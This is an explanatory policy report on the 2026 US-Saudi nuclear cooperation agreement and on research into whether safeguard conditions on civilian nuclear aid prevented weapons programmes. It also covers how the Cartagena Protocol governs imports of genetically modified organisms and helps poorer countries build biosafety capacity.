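President Trump has written that there will be no enrichment. But i24NEWS's *Trump pushes for Saudi nuclear deal in letter* reports that his letter to Congress describes an agreement that permits transfers of sensitive nuclear technology for a joint study, or later by written agreement. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, sees no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia soon because "they don't even have a nuclear reactor yet."

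According to press reports, the United States might build and run any enrichment plant itself as a "black box" that Saudi staff could not enter. The Arms Control Association doubts that this would work for long, because the Saudi regulator may need to know how the plant works and the Saudi government could seize the plant after a quarrel.

*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Saudi Arabia would be free after ten years to enrich alone or with another partner if the study comes out against enrichment. Two side letters that might confirm this remain secret.

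Saudi Arabia signed a bilateral safeguards agreement instead of the Additional Protocol. The IAEA would carry out the agreement, and its Board must approve it before any cooperation starts. The terms are fairly demanding for sites involved in cooperation with the United States. Inspectors can enter at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and may take environmental samples. Saudi Arabia must also give the IAEA a ten-year plan of its fuel-cycle activities.

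Without an Additional Protocol, some nuclear-related sites could go uninspected. For example, Saudi engineers working without American help might open a workshop to build centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Routine inspections under the comprehensive agreement would not cover the workshop as long as it held no uranium. The bilateral agreement would not cover it either, because no American cooperation would take place there. With an Additional Protocol, the IAEA could request access. The Arms Control Association's *Why the U.S. Senate Should Reject the Proposed U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) also lists uranium mines and mills among the places left out.

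How much this matters depends on who builds the Saudi programme. Saudi Arabia promises to work with "qualified suppliers", mainly companies that American authorities license or fund, though the two governments may add others. Nearly every important site will be under the stricter inspections if those suppliers build everything, but much of the programme could lie outside them if Saudi Arabia also builds with Chinese or Russian partners.

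It is also doubtful whether enrichment on these terms would comply with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2011 guidelines. The American government could argue that a bilateral agreement approved by the IAEA's Board counts as an appropriate safeguards agreement. But the guidelines' phrase "pending this" suggests that the recipient should be working towards an Additional Protocol, and Saudi Arabia has not committed to one. The American government's published assessment of the agreement does not address the question.

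The agreement went to Congress on 24 August 2026. Two Democratic senators moved to block it on 15 October (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, 2026). On 1 December they expected a Senate vote within days, but Zengerle thought a majority in both houses unlikely (*US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026).

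*Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute on the Gulf states, expects the 30-year agreement to take effect later in December. The Democrats won both houses in November, so the next Congress may still hinder exports. The agreement with China, which took effect in 1985, is a precedent. Congress required the president to certify China's good conduct before export licences could be issued, and no president did so until 1998.

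Trump has added a condition that is not in the text. On 23 July he wrote that the deal was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel. This is not a safety condition, since recognising Israel would not help secure a reactor or its fuel.

### Uniform rules and bargained terms

In all three cases, whether a condition held depended more on how hard it was to waive than on how strict or widely supported it was. US law requires comprehensive safeguards, so the exemption for India took a vote of both houses of Congress, and the Saudi agreement keeps the requirement.

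The Additional Protocol has weaker legal backing, although 144 states have ratified one. A 2020 US defence law bars the president from sending Congress the required assessment of a new agreement with a partner that has no protocol unless he first submits a report justifying the exception. The Arms Control Association took one such report, which arrived in November 2025, as a sign that the administration had given up the demand for a protocol.

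Bargaining can also produce stricter terms than a common rule. The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would probably not have agreed to require every buyer to renounce enrichment, since several had objected even to the milder criteria of 2011, but the Emirates accepted that condition individually. One bargain can also affect another. Because the Emirati agreement has a revision clause, a concession to Saudi Arabia could loosen the strictest agreement in the region. It would also support Iran's longstanding objection to being singled out for tighter limits than other states without nuclear weapons.

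Suppliers give several reasons for treating buyers differently, including what the buyer can already do. India already had reactors, reprocessing plants and bombs. Refusing to trade would not have removed them, but a deal at least brought inspectors into more of its reactors. This reasoning does not explain the Saudi terms, since Saudi Arabia has no working reactor. Menton calls the enrichment concessions gratuitous for a programme at such an early stage.

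Alliances and diplomacy explain more of the supplier states' decisions. In its nuclear deal with India, the United States wanted a partner against a rising China. The Biden administration considered nuclear cooperation with Saudi Arabia partly because, according to Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*, the Saudis had made it a condition for normal relations with Israel.

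Critics reply that friendship is a poor guide to risk. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible" if Iran developed a bomb. WNYC's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* quotes Congressman Brad Sherman's public demand that Congress insist on the Emirati terms.

Supplier states also seek trade. The U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) promises exports and jobs alongside high standards of non-proliferation. The Bush administration also predicted reactor sales to India, but no American company has sold India a reactor since 2008.

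Supporters of the Saudi agreement add that if the United States holds out for strict terms, Russia or China will sell on looser ones. This is plausible for reactors, because Saudi Arabia has invited bids from Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies. It is less convincing for enrichment, because neither Russia nor China has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology, although both cooperate with it on nuclear energy. Russia's state company Rosatom also prefers to sell fuel for the whole life of its reactors, so it would lose business if its customers made their own.

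## Did safety conditions keep civilian nuclear aid out of weapons programmes?

Safety conditions probably kept some civilian nuclear aid out of weapons programmes, but the evidence is indirect. Most researchers have asked whether states that received nuclear aid were more likely to seek or build a bomb. They disagree, and even a settled answer would not show what the conditions achieved, because most of the aid they studied came with conditions.

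The most direct evidence on safety conditions shows that the screening of IAEA projects was weak. For years, American reviewers had to judge nearly all proposals by their titles alone. It is harder to tell whether the same aid would have done more harm without conditions. The best clues come from individual countries, especially India and Yugoslavia.

### How civilian aid could lead to a bomb

In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), the political scientist Miller lists three possible routes from nuclear energy to nuclear weapons, although he thinks people exaggerate the danger.

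A civilian nuclear programme can give a state the means to build weapons. It trains physicists and engineers, and the plants that reprocess fuel or enrich uranium for reactors can also make material for weapons.

A civilian nuclear programme can also create a motive to build weapons, because managers in the nuclear industry may lobby for a weapons project that would bring them money and prestige. It can provide cover for such a project as well. The NPT guarantees its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, so a government can say that an enrichment plant is for making reactor fuel.

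These routes lead to different predictions. If aid makes weapons easier to build, a state should be more likely both to start a weapons programme and to finish it. A motive should matter mainly at the start, while cover helps a government that has already decided to seek weapons. Researchers therefore study the pursuit of weapons separately from their acquisition.

### Three studies that found a link

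In *Importing the Bomb* (2009), Kroenig compiled new data on the most dangerous kind of nuclear aid, sensitive transfers such as the export of reprocessing technology, and found that they were an important factor in the spread of nuclear weapons. Suppliers once sold some of this technology openly for civilian use, but today it moves mostly through illegal networks.

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation and concluded that even seemingly innocuous help, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, made states more likely to seek nuclear weapons and eventually to get them.

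Neither of them examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, the most widely available source of help. Brown and Kaplow (2014) did, in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, using data on its projects since 1972. They expected some projects to make a weapons programme cheaper and therefore more likely. They found that states receiving help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were more likely to pursue weapons. The link was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it, and they judged it large enough to matter.

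Help of this kind is a small part of what the IAEA does. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the programme's 2007 spending in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2009). The IAEA's category for fuel-cycle and materials technology shared 0.8% of the $93.3 million with three other areas, so it received less than $750,000. Nuclear power received another 3.6%. Unless Brown and Kaplow define the fuel cycle far more broadly than the IAEA does, their result provides little evidence about most of the programme.

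### Why a link need not be an effect

States that already want weapons have a reason to seek nuclear aid, so aid and weapons programmes would tend to occur together even if the aid made no difference.

An invented example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose that 10 of 100 states want a bomb and will pursue one whether or not they receive aid. Six of them ask for and receive fuel-cycle aid because it is useful to them, as do nine of the other 90 states, for their power stations. A researcher would then find weapons programmes in 6 of the 15 states that received aid, or 40%, and in 4 of the 85 that did not, or about 5%. The rate is more than eight times higher among recipients, even though aid had no effect on whether any state pursued a bomb.

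Researchers usually address this problem by comparing states that are alike in other ways, such as in wealth and in having hostile neighbours. This accounts only for factors they can measure, which do not include governments' secret intentions.

Dates provide some evidence about whether aid led to a weapons programme, since aid that arrives after a programme has begun cannot have caused it. Researchers therefore need to separate a state's decision to start a programme from its decision to continue one. A government with a secret programme has good reason to ask for fuel-cycle help, and a study that combined the two decisions would count such requests as evidence that aid leads to weapons programmes. Dates can still mislead, because a government may want a bomb for years before outsiders can see a programme.

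These results do not settle the matter. Brown and Kaplow found a link for fuel-cycle help, which would cut the cost of a bomb most, but a state that wanted a bomb would also ask for that help. Fuhrmann's link extends to training and research reactors, which are less obvious requests for a state seeking a bomb, but his count of agreements may partly measure a government's general enthusiasm for nuclear technology.

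Bias can also make aid look less harmful than it is. If suppliers refuse aid to the states they most distrust, the states that receive it will be unusually safe.

### Studies that found no link, or the opposite

Other statistical studies got different results. According to Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, Philipp Bleek used hazard models, which estimate the chance that a state will take a given step in a given year if it has not yet done so, and his results supported neither Kroenig nor Fuhrmann. In some of the models, states that received civilian aid were significantly less likely to acquire weapons. Bleek did not believe that aid could have this effect and suspected that he had left out another factor. That factor could be suppliers' caution about whom they help. Alexander Montgomery got a similar result and was more willing to believe it.

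Miller compared states with nuclear energy programmes to states without them. He counted a state as having a programme if it was generating electricity with reactors or building reactors to do so. States with programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue nuclear weapons or, if they did pursue them, to succeed.

| Researchers | What they examined | Link with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
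| Kroenig | Sensitive transfers, such as reprocessing technology | Positive |
| Fuhrmann | Agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation | Positive, for pursuing and for acquiring |
| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA projects since 1972 | Positive for pursuing, in the case of fuel-cycle help |
| Miller | Programmes to generate nuclear electricity | Not significant, for pursuing or for acquiring |

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A state can sign a cooperation agreement, train physicists and run a research reactor without planning a power station, while one with many power reactors may buy all its fuel abroad and never enrich uranium. Miller notes that even in some of the work by Kroenig and by Brown and Kaplow, the link with energy programmes was surprisingly weak.

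Miller's finding of "not significantly more likely" does not rule out a real but moderate effect, which could easily escape detection because few states have ever tried to build a bomb.

Together, the studies are fairly good evidence that help with enrichment or reprocessing raises the risk of nuclear proliferation, since it helps with the hardest part of building a bomb. The evidence that ordinary civilian aid raises the risk is much weaker.

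### Yugoslavia

Hymans offers a reason to take the negative results seriously. He thinks most analysts wrongly assume that a recipient gets whatever a supplier gives. Much of the necessary skill comes from hands-on experience, which suppliers often do not or cannot pass on. A weapons programme also needs scientists willing to spend years on a secret project that other countries condemn.

Foreign aid can make those scientists harder to control. Hymans borrows an idea from the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished three responses to an unsatisfactory organisation: leaving, complaining, and staying loyal. A physicist who trained in Paris or Chicago has friends and perhaps a job offer abroad, so she risks less by arguing with her director or leaving.

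Hymans uses Yugoslavia under its communist leader Tito as a test case. The country received generous nuclear help from the United States, the Soviet Union and European states at a time when suppliers imposed few controls. If aid led straight to weapons, Yugoslavia should have built them. Instead, many of its scientists argued or left, and the programme collapsed. Hymans concludes that the programme's foreign ties hastened its collapse.

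Yugoslavia is only one case, and Hymans accepts that aid brought some states closer to a bomb. He criticises the early export of weapons-grade uranium as fuel for research reactors. He also does not credit safety conditions in his explanation, because Yugoslavia faced so few of them.

### How officials screened IAEA projects

Any condition on how a project may be used depends on someone examining the project first. For IAEA assistance, the agency's safeguards staff or the governments on its Board could do this, but both started late.

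American officials told the GAO for its 1997 audit, *IAEA's Technical Cooperation Program*, that they did not systematically review all technical cooperation projects for conflicts with US non-proliferation goals. The US Energy Department and its national laboratories then began to examine proposals. The IAEA's Safeguards Department did not begin its own reviews until 2004, although the IAEA in 1979 had issued the principles that contain its two-part test for safeguards.

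GAO found that American reviewers examined 1,565 proposals from 1998 to 2006 but received only the title for 1,519 of them, or 97%. The 1,565 were all the proposals under review, though people sometimes describe them all as suspicious projects. The laboratories raised a possible concern or asked for more information about only some of them, 43 in total. These included help with power reactors, research reactors, the handling of nuclear fuel and materials testing.

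The IAEA approved at least 34 of the 43 proposals that raised possible concerns. Four others failed, and the auditors did not trace the remaining five, which the laboratories had assessed in a classified study. These approvals do not prove that the IAEA helped anyone build weapons, since a possible concern may turn out to be unfounded. The other 1,522 proposals may not all have been safe either, because reviewers can't learn much from a title.

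Even longer descriptions often left out important technical details. For example, a proposal might include hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling highly radioactive material. Hospital suppliers use them to make medical isotopes, but they can also be used to extract plutonium. Without the specifications, the laboratories could not tell how risky a particular hot cell would be.

The timetable also gave other governments little time to review proposals. States submitted their ideas to the IAEA in September, its staff had settled which proposals to support by the following July, and the Board voted that November. The IAEA treated proposals as confidential while it developed them with the recipient. Other governments typically received information on them about two weeks before the vote, when changes were hardest to make.

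In 2006 Iran asked the IAEA for help with a project titled "Strengthening Safety Capabilities for the Construction of a Research Reactor". The title did not mention that this was the heavy-water reactor near Arak, a type well suited to making plutonium, although Iran said that it would produce medical isotopes. IAEA staff approved the proposal for funding, but the United States and other governments objected, and the Board refused it.

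The last check therefore worked, partly because governments already knew about Arak. It might have missed a less well-known site. Iran still kept building the reactor for years without the IAEA's help.

It is unclear how the Safeguards Department's reviewers judged the Arak request. The IAEA keeps the results of their reviews secret and would not tell GAO even how many proposals had caused concern. GAO could not assess how well the reviewers did. They also check every purchase under a running project, so they may well have stopped things no outsider heard about.

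The United States also fell short. The State Department was supposed to raise the laboratories' concerns with the IAEA, but it could document what it had done in only one case, Arak. A 2005 reorganisation had cut the staff working on the IAEA and the NPT from 14 to 5.

### When a recipient broke the rules

The IAEA was also slow to link assistance to a state's conduct. Its Board found in September 2005 that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, but assistance continued without restrictions until February 2007, after the UN Security Council had passed a resolution.

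In 2008 Syria asked for a study of whether it could build a nuclear power plant, while the IAEA was investigating claims that it had secretly built a reactor. The Director General thought it would be wrong to block the project before anyone had verified the claims. The United States first called approval "wholly inappropriate" but allowed the project to go ahead after receiving assurances that it would be closely monitored.

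The official in charge of technical cooperation told the auditors that "there are no good countries and there are no bad countries" in the programme. This attitude follows from the Statute, which forbids political conditions, and IAEA officials said only the Board could decide otherwise. A programme open to everyone gives more governments a reason to stay in the IAEA and accept its inspectors. But a state under suspicion keeps its aid unless other governments agree to stop it.

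Any IAEA member qualified for help, with or without comprehensive safeguards. In 2007, 17 states and territories without such safeguards in force received $6.7 million, about 7% of the total. Thirteen of them belonged to the NPT and had missed its deadline for concluding a safeguards agreement, most by more than ten years. Many were poor countries with hardly any nuclear industry, such as Chad and Sierra Leone, so the immediate danger was small. Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and was outside the treaty, received a third of the $6.7 million.

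### What has changed since the audit

Some of the screening has improved. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, his testimony to Congress as a GAO director, Aloise (2011) reported that governments received project descriptions five weeks before the 2010 vote instead of the usual two. The Energy Department official who coordinated the American reviews welcomed the extra time but did not think the descriptions had become significantly more informative. His department still considered them generally insufficient for a reliable judgement.

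State Department officials were more positive. They told GAO that they were getting more information and getting it earlier, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. The evidence for this improvement is the word of the department, whose officials had been responsible for the earlier failings. The recommendation also called for the IAEA to share the results of its internal reviews, and GAO reports no change on that point. The State Department has since made one person responsible for keeping records on problematic proposals.

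GAO's follow-up ends in 2013, so the state of screening today is largely unknown to outsiders.

Fellowships remain hard to monitor. At the time of the audit, the IAEA awarded about 1,600 a year and did not systematically track what fellows did afterwards. In 2011 it launched an online system for staying in touch with them, but participation is voluntary, and a scientist who had joined a weapons programme would be unlikely to report it.

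The United States now refuses fellows from countries it lists as sponsors of terrorism. This keeps some knowledge from dangerous governments. If Hymans is right, it also has a drawback, because it removes one way for scientists from those countries to make foreign contacts and leave.

### Did the conditions lower the risk?

The statistical studies can't show directly whether safety conditions worked. Every state that receives IAEA assistance promises to use it peacefully, so Brown and Kaplow had no comparison group that received the same help without the promise. The positive link they found between assistance and weapons programmes is equally consistent with conditions that did nothing and conditions that halved the danger.

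The State Department has argued that there is no evidence that any IAEA project in a state it lists as a sponsor of terrorism has contributed to weapons of mass destruction. GAO replied that this doesn't prove the projects made no contribution, because so little was known about them. GAO's logic is right, but the same objection would apply to almost any programme that trains people.

Miller provides better evidence that conditions help. He argues that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier but politically harder, for two reasons.

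Others are more likely to notice a weapons effort in a state that has a nuclear energy programme. Such a state regularly buys equipment from foreign companies, which gives intelligence agencies a chance to watch or infiltrate the programme. Its reactors and research centres are visible targets. Most of its facilities are also under safeguards, so inspectors visit them.

The other reason is that such a state has more to lose than one without reactors. If it is caught, suppliers can cut off the fuel and parts its power stations depend on.

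Miller believes that these restraints exist largely because governments feared that civilian nuclear energy would spread weapons and took precautions. If he is right, the early warnings helped to prevent the spread they predicted. Safety conditions account for only part of the effect, since spying and ordinary commercial dependence also contribute, and Miller describes his evidence for the two restraints as preliminary. Still, his argument suggests that inspections and the threat of losing supplies did more than the screening of proposals.

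### Would the same aid without conditions have been worse?

India's case is the strongest reason to think that inspections mattered. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully, but no inspectors checked that it did. India took plutonium from the reactor for its 1974 test and called the explosion peaceful. Inspections might not have stopped a determined government, but they would have forced it either to break its obligations openly or to build another reactor in secret.

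Yugoslavia also received a great deal of aid under few controls but never built a bomb. Together, the two cases suggest that unconditional aid is dangerous mainly where a government is determined to build a weapon and can keep its scientists. A supplier can rarely be sure of either in advance, which is a good reason to attach conditions to aid for every recipient.

The effect of conditions should also depend on the kind of aid, and be greatest for materials and facilities, because inspectors can count plutonium and seal a store. Conditions can do much less about skills. The American laboratories warned that training outside the IAEA's four sensitive areas may still teach people to handle radioactive materials or understand the chemistry of nuclear fuel. Dropping the safeguards rules for projects on crops or tsetse flies would probably not have brought anyone much closer to a bomb.

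Miller cites research suggesting that competition between nuclear suppliers leads them to relax their export standards. A recipient may also get technology from the IAEA that supplier states would refuse to provide. In 2007 the State Department examined three IAEA projects that supported Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. It concluded that the United States and other responsible members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group would have refused to transfer the same technology if Iran had asked them directly.

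## How does the Cartagena Protocol link biotechnology to biosafety?

Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, the importing state sets the conditions, whereas in nuclear trade the supplier does. A company that wants to send genetically modified seed to a member country for planting must first ask that country's government, which can agree, refuse or add terms.

The Protocol also commits its members to help poorer countries assess modified organisms and handle them safely. This commitment is much narrower than the IAEA's, since it doesn't cover supplying the organisms or teaching anyone how to make them. Even this limited help has fallen short. In 2020, just over half of reporting members had all the laws and procedures they needed to carry out the Protocol.

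Governments adopted the Protocol in January 2000 under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 treaty on protecting and using nature. It took effect in September 2003 and has more than 170 members, though the United States, the largest grower of genetically modified crops, has not joined.

The Protocol applies to *living modified organisms*, which are living things with a new combination of genetic material made by modern biotechnology. This includes a modified maize seed but not flour milled from it, because flour cannot grow. The definition covers laboratory work on DNA and the fusion of cells from distantly related organisms. It does not cover random mutation, so it also excludes the salt-tolerant rice that an agriculture ministry might breed with an IAEA irradiator.

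### One application from start to finish

Suppose a seed company in South Africa wants to sell insect-resistant maize to farmers in another African country. The maize carries a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars, including stem borers. Both countries are parties to the Protocol, and the second country has never imported this variety.

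The company needs *advance informed agreement*, a procedure in which the importing state decides whether to allow the first import of an organism meant for release into the environment. The procedure does not apply to seed that is only passing through the country or is meant for a sealed laboratory, although the government may regulate both under its own law.

Under Article 8, South Africa must first notify the other country's biosafety authority in writing or require the company to do so. Whoever sends the notice must describe the plant, the inserted gene, the intended use and the quantity, attach any existing risk assessment, and state whether South Africa itself allows the maize. South African law must require the company's information to be accurate.

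The authority then has 90 days to acknowledge the file (Article 9). It says whether the file looks complete and whether the country will decide under its own legislation or the Protocol's procedure.

The next step is the risk assessment, under Article 15 and an annex on method. Assessors list the ways the new trait could do harm, estimate how likely and serious each would be, and then judge whether the overall risk is acceptable or manageable. For this maize, they would ask whether the protein kills harmless insects as well as borers, and what happens when pollen reaches a neighbour's field, since many African farmers save seed from one year to the next. The borers might also become resistant, as one common species already has in South Africa.

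The importing state must ensure that someone carries out the assessment. It can require the exporter to do it and to pay for it. This helps a poor country with few scientists, but its officials still need to be able to judge whether the exporter's report is sound.

The authority must announce a decision within 270 days of receiving the notification (Article 10). It can approve the maize, with or without conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information, or extend the deadline by a stated period. It must give reasons for any decision except unconditional approval, and say how an approval applies to later shipments of the same maize.

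| Day | Date in the example | Step | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 March | The authority receives the notification | 8 |
| 90 | 30 May | Last day to acknowledge it | 9 |
| 270 | 26 November | Last day to announce a decision | 10 |

Time spent waiting for the company does not count toward the deadline. If the authority asks for results from local field trials and the company takes 120 days to send them, the deadline moves to 26 March of the next year.

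One condition might require farmers to plant some ordinary maize beside the modified kind, so that borers without resistance survive and breed with the resistant ones. The government may also consider the social and economic effects of harm to biodiversity, especially on indigenous and local communities, as long as it respects its other international obligations.

Under Article 12, the government can change its decision, including an approval, at any time in light of new scientific information. It must then tell the company and the other members within 30 days and give its reasons. The company can ask for a review if circumstances change or new evidence appears, and the government must respond with reasons within 90 days.

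The deadlines are weak because silence never counts as consent. If the authority misses both, the company still may not ship the seed, and the Protocol gives it no tribunal to complain to. An understaffed office can therefore keep a crop out by leaving the file unprocessed.

### Grain for eating

Most modified maize and soya crosses borders as grain for food, animal feed or processing, and the Protocol has a simpler procedure for it. If a member approves a crop for its own market and the crop might be exported as a commodity, Article 11 requires the member to report the approval within 15 days to the Biosafety Clearing-House, the Protocol's online database. Exporters do not have to notify each importing government. Other governments can check the database and decide under their own laws whether to let the grain in.

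This shifts much of the work to the importing country, which has to watch the database and have a law to apply. A developing country without such a law can announce through the database that it will decide on each new organism within 270 days, after a risk assessment. If it doesn't communicate a decision, that implies neither consent nor refusal. In practice, a country that has passed no law and made no announcement has few means of stopping a shipment.

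A farmer who buys imported genetically modified maize as grain can plant some of it, introducing an organism into the environment that no one has assessed for release. Shipping documents must therefore state that the cargo may contain living modified organisms and is not intended for planting. In 2002, before the Protocol took effect, several southern African governments accepted American maize as food aid only if it was milled first, so that it could not be planted.

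### Deciding without scientific certainty

Governments often have to decide before the science is complete. Article 10 allows them to make decisions to avoid or minimise possible harm even when its extent is scientifically uncertain. Article 11 contains the same clause for grain.

In the maize example, the authority could refuse the seed because nobody has studied how the protein affects a local moth. It could also approve planting in a small area and require monitoring. The clause permits caution but doesn't require a ban, and the risk must still be assessed. Under the annex, missing knowledge should not necessarily be taken as evidence of either danger or safety.

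The objection to the clause is that it lets a government refuse indefinitely on thin evidence. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules on food safety and plant health are stricter: they allow provisional restrictions when evidence is insufficient, but the government must look for the missing evidence and review the restriction within a reasonable time. The Protocol does not require a government to look for more evidence.

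Most importing states belong to both the Protocol and the WTO, so trade rules limit the freedom they gained under the Protocol. The Protocol's preamble leaves unclear which prevails, since it states both that the Protocol does not change existing obligations and that it is not subordinate to other agreements. When the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European delays in approving modified crops, a WTO panel ruled in 2006 that it did not have to take the Protocol into account, because not every WTO member had joined it. A government that refuses American maize may therefore still have to defend its decision under trade law alone.

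### What help the treaty promises, and who pays

All of this requires scientists, lawyers, laboratories and customs officers, and many members had very few of them when they joined. The Protocol's *Article 22. Capacity-Building* requires members to cooperate in building up biosafety staff and institutions in developing countries and former communist economies. It covers biotechnology only "to the extent that it is required for biosafety".

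Under this qualifier, a laboratory that can detect a modified gene in a grain sample is clearly required for biosafety, but one that breeds insect-resistant cowpeas is not, even if the country wants it more. Article 22 also requires members to take full account of poorer countries' needs for technology and know-how, but it refers to the parent Convention for the terms. A government that joined the Protocol hoping for a biotechnology industry therefore had few commitments to hold the richer members to.

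Article 28 makes the Global Environment Facility, a fund that donor governments refill every four years, the Protocol's main source of finance. Richer members may also pay directly or through regional bodies, and the article sets no amount for any of this funding.

The Facility's largest effort was to help countries write *national biosafety frameworks*. A framework sets out the law, the responsible offices, how applications are assessed and how the public can take part. In the maize example, it specifies who receives the application and who signs the decision.

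Members also post their laws, decisions and summaries of risk assessments on the Biosafety Clearing-House, so a small country can read how others judged the same genetically modified maize. An assessment made for South African fields may not fit that country's insects and soils, however. The Protocol's secretariat keeps a roster of experts that governments can call on if they have no suitable experts of their own.

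### What the evaluators found

The Facility's Independent Evaluation Office (GEF IEO) evaluated this support in 2005. Its evaluators visited 11 countries and read 38 finished frameworks. They credited the Facility with speeding up ratification and starting frameworks in more than 130 countries, but found that the projects were underfunded and did not allow enough for the complexity of national conditions.

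The main project's goal also narrowed over time. According to a later review by GEF IEO, the project ended up aiming only at draft frameworks, "not at having the actual mechanisms in place", so a country could complete it successfully and still have no working regulator. Officials who used the project's manuals found them helpful for getting started, but reported shortages of money and staff and poor coordination between ministries, according to GEF IEO.

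Seven years later, capacity building was still far more common than the ability to assess risks. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Independent Evaluation of the Action Plan for Building Capacities* (2012), the consultant Elsa Da Costa found that 119 members, or 83% of those that answered, had carried out some capacity building. Only 63, or 45%, had acquired the ability to assess risks themselves. Half had guidelines for doing so, and 80% still had many unmet needs. Of the 18 members that reported no needs, 14 came from the group of Western European and similar states.

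Da Costa's other findings help explain the gap. Donors tended to fund what suited their own priorities, and some of the national officials responsible for the Protocol had never heard of the plan meant to guide them. Governments thought the expert roster was very useful but seldom used it, because the countries that needed experts had no money to pay them. Very few of the activities concerned technology transfer.

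The most detailed figures come from the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Assessment and Review of the Effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol* (2020), which compares national reports with a baseline from around 2011.

| Members that reported | Share in 2020 | Change since the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| having taken all necessary legal and other measures | 55% | +8 points |
| the same, in Africa | 30% | +10 points |
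| having adequate institutional capacity | 65% | +19 points |
| having received a notification for release into the environment | 21% | −13 points |
| having made an import decision on such a release | 19% | −14 points |

In Latin America and the Caribbean, only 8% had taken all the necessary measures. Almost every member had permanent biosafety staff, but only about half thought they had enough. More members had trained laboratory staff to detect modified organisms (96%) than had trained customs officers (59%).

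These figures probably overstate how well the parties as a whole are doing. Governments assessed themselves, and the secretariat counted only those that had reported by January 2020 and had also supplied data for the baseline. A country without a working biosafety office is less likely to have done either.

The Protocol's central procedure is rarely used. The last two rows of the table show that only 19 members had received a notification of the kind in the maize example, and only 15 had made a decision. This may be partly because companies often apply through a local subsidiary or research institute, so officials treat the case as domestic, and partly because the procedure covers only the first import. Nearly two-thirds of members had carried out risk assessments, so many of those assessments must have concerned something else, such as grain.

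Funding was getting scarcer. The compliance committee had repeatedly asked donors to help members that were breaking the rules because they lacked funds, and it noted with regret that none of these appeals had raised any money. It also cited the low priority many governments give biosafety as a cause, which money alone would not fix.

### From the 2022 plans to Yerevan

The members discussed these results in Montreal in December 2022. In the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Protocol* (2022), they recorded "grave concern" that only about half of them had taken all the necessary measures. They also noted that fewer members than before had obtained funding from outside their own budgets.

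The secretariat's 2020 draft of the members' appeal to donors listed laws, risk assessment, detection, public participation and liability as priorities for support. The members added three more, including technology transfer. They also encouraged each other to support developing countries' participation in biotechnology research. These passages don't oblige anyone to pay, but they show that the recipients still wanted more than Article 22 provides for.

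The same meeting adopted two plans, one for carrying out the Protocol and one for capacity building. Progress on them is easier to check than on the plan Da Costa reviewed, which set no deadlines and assigned no responsibility for particular tasks. According to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Fifth assessment and review of the effectiveness of the Cartagena Protocol*, the indicators include the share of members with qualified staff, adequate national budgets for biosafety and access to the equipment needed to detect modified organisms. Several indicators had no baseline because nobody had asked about them before.

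Members also began work on guidance for organisms that are hard to control through import consent. An engineered gene drive makes a trait spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance would. Mosquitoes that carry one could fly across a border without the consent of the government on the other side. The Protocol requires a state to warn its neighbours of such an unintended crossing, but this gives them much less control than a right to refuse would. In 2020 some 70% of reporting members said that they could respond to such a crossing.

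At their next meeting, which opened in Cali in 2024, the members encouraged eligible countries to apply for unused money that the Global Environment Facility had notionally set aside for the Protocol, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity. The Facility gives each country an allocation to divide among environmental projects, so a biosafety office has to compete with forest and national park projects for its own government's support.

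Preparations for the 2026 meeting were mostly technical. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Overview of activities for Parties and observers in the 2025-2026 biennium* lists a July 2025 meeting of risk assessment experts and a September workshop in Slovenia on detecting modified organisms and the role of customs. National reports were due by 28 February 2026. In August, a preparatory body in Nairobi agreed on a recommendation about the review of the Protocol, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

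The members then met in Yerevan in October 2026. EconoTimes' *COP17 Plenary Adopts 14 Decisions as Cali Fund Talks Continue* (2026) cites an IISD count of eight decisions under the Protocol on 23 October. The subjects that day across the three biodiversity treaties included compliance, reporting and public awareness. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists a decision on the risk assessment of living modified organisms.

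The outlook for funding is poor. The conference announced $560 million through the Global Environment Facility and a related fund, but that money is for biodiversity as a whole. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that delegates pointed to a 27% fall in environmental funding for 2026 to 2030. Biosafety was already struggling to get a share when more money was available.

### Rules without means, or a real power to decide?

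Critics of the Protocol complain that it gave poor countries rules they could not apply and kept useful crops from their farmers.

The evaluations largely support the first. A country with a draft framework, too few staff and no money for outside experts has a right that it can't use well. But the share of members with adequate institutional capacity rose by 19 percentage points in about a decade, and 96% of the decisions in the Biosafety Clearing-House come with a risk assessment. This progress is slow and depends on funding that is now shrinking.

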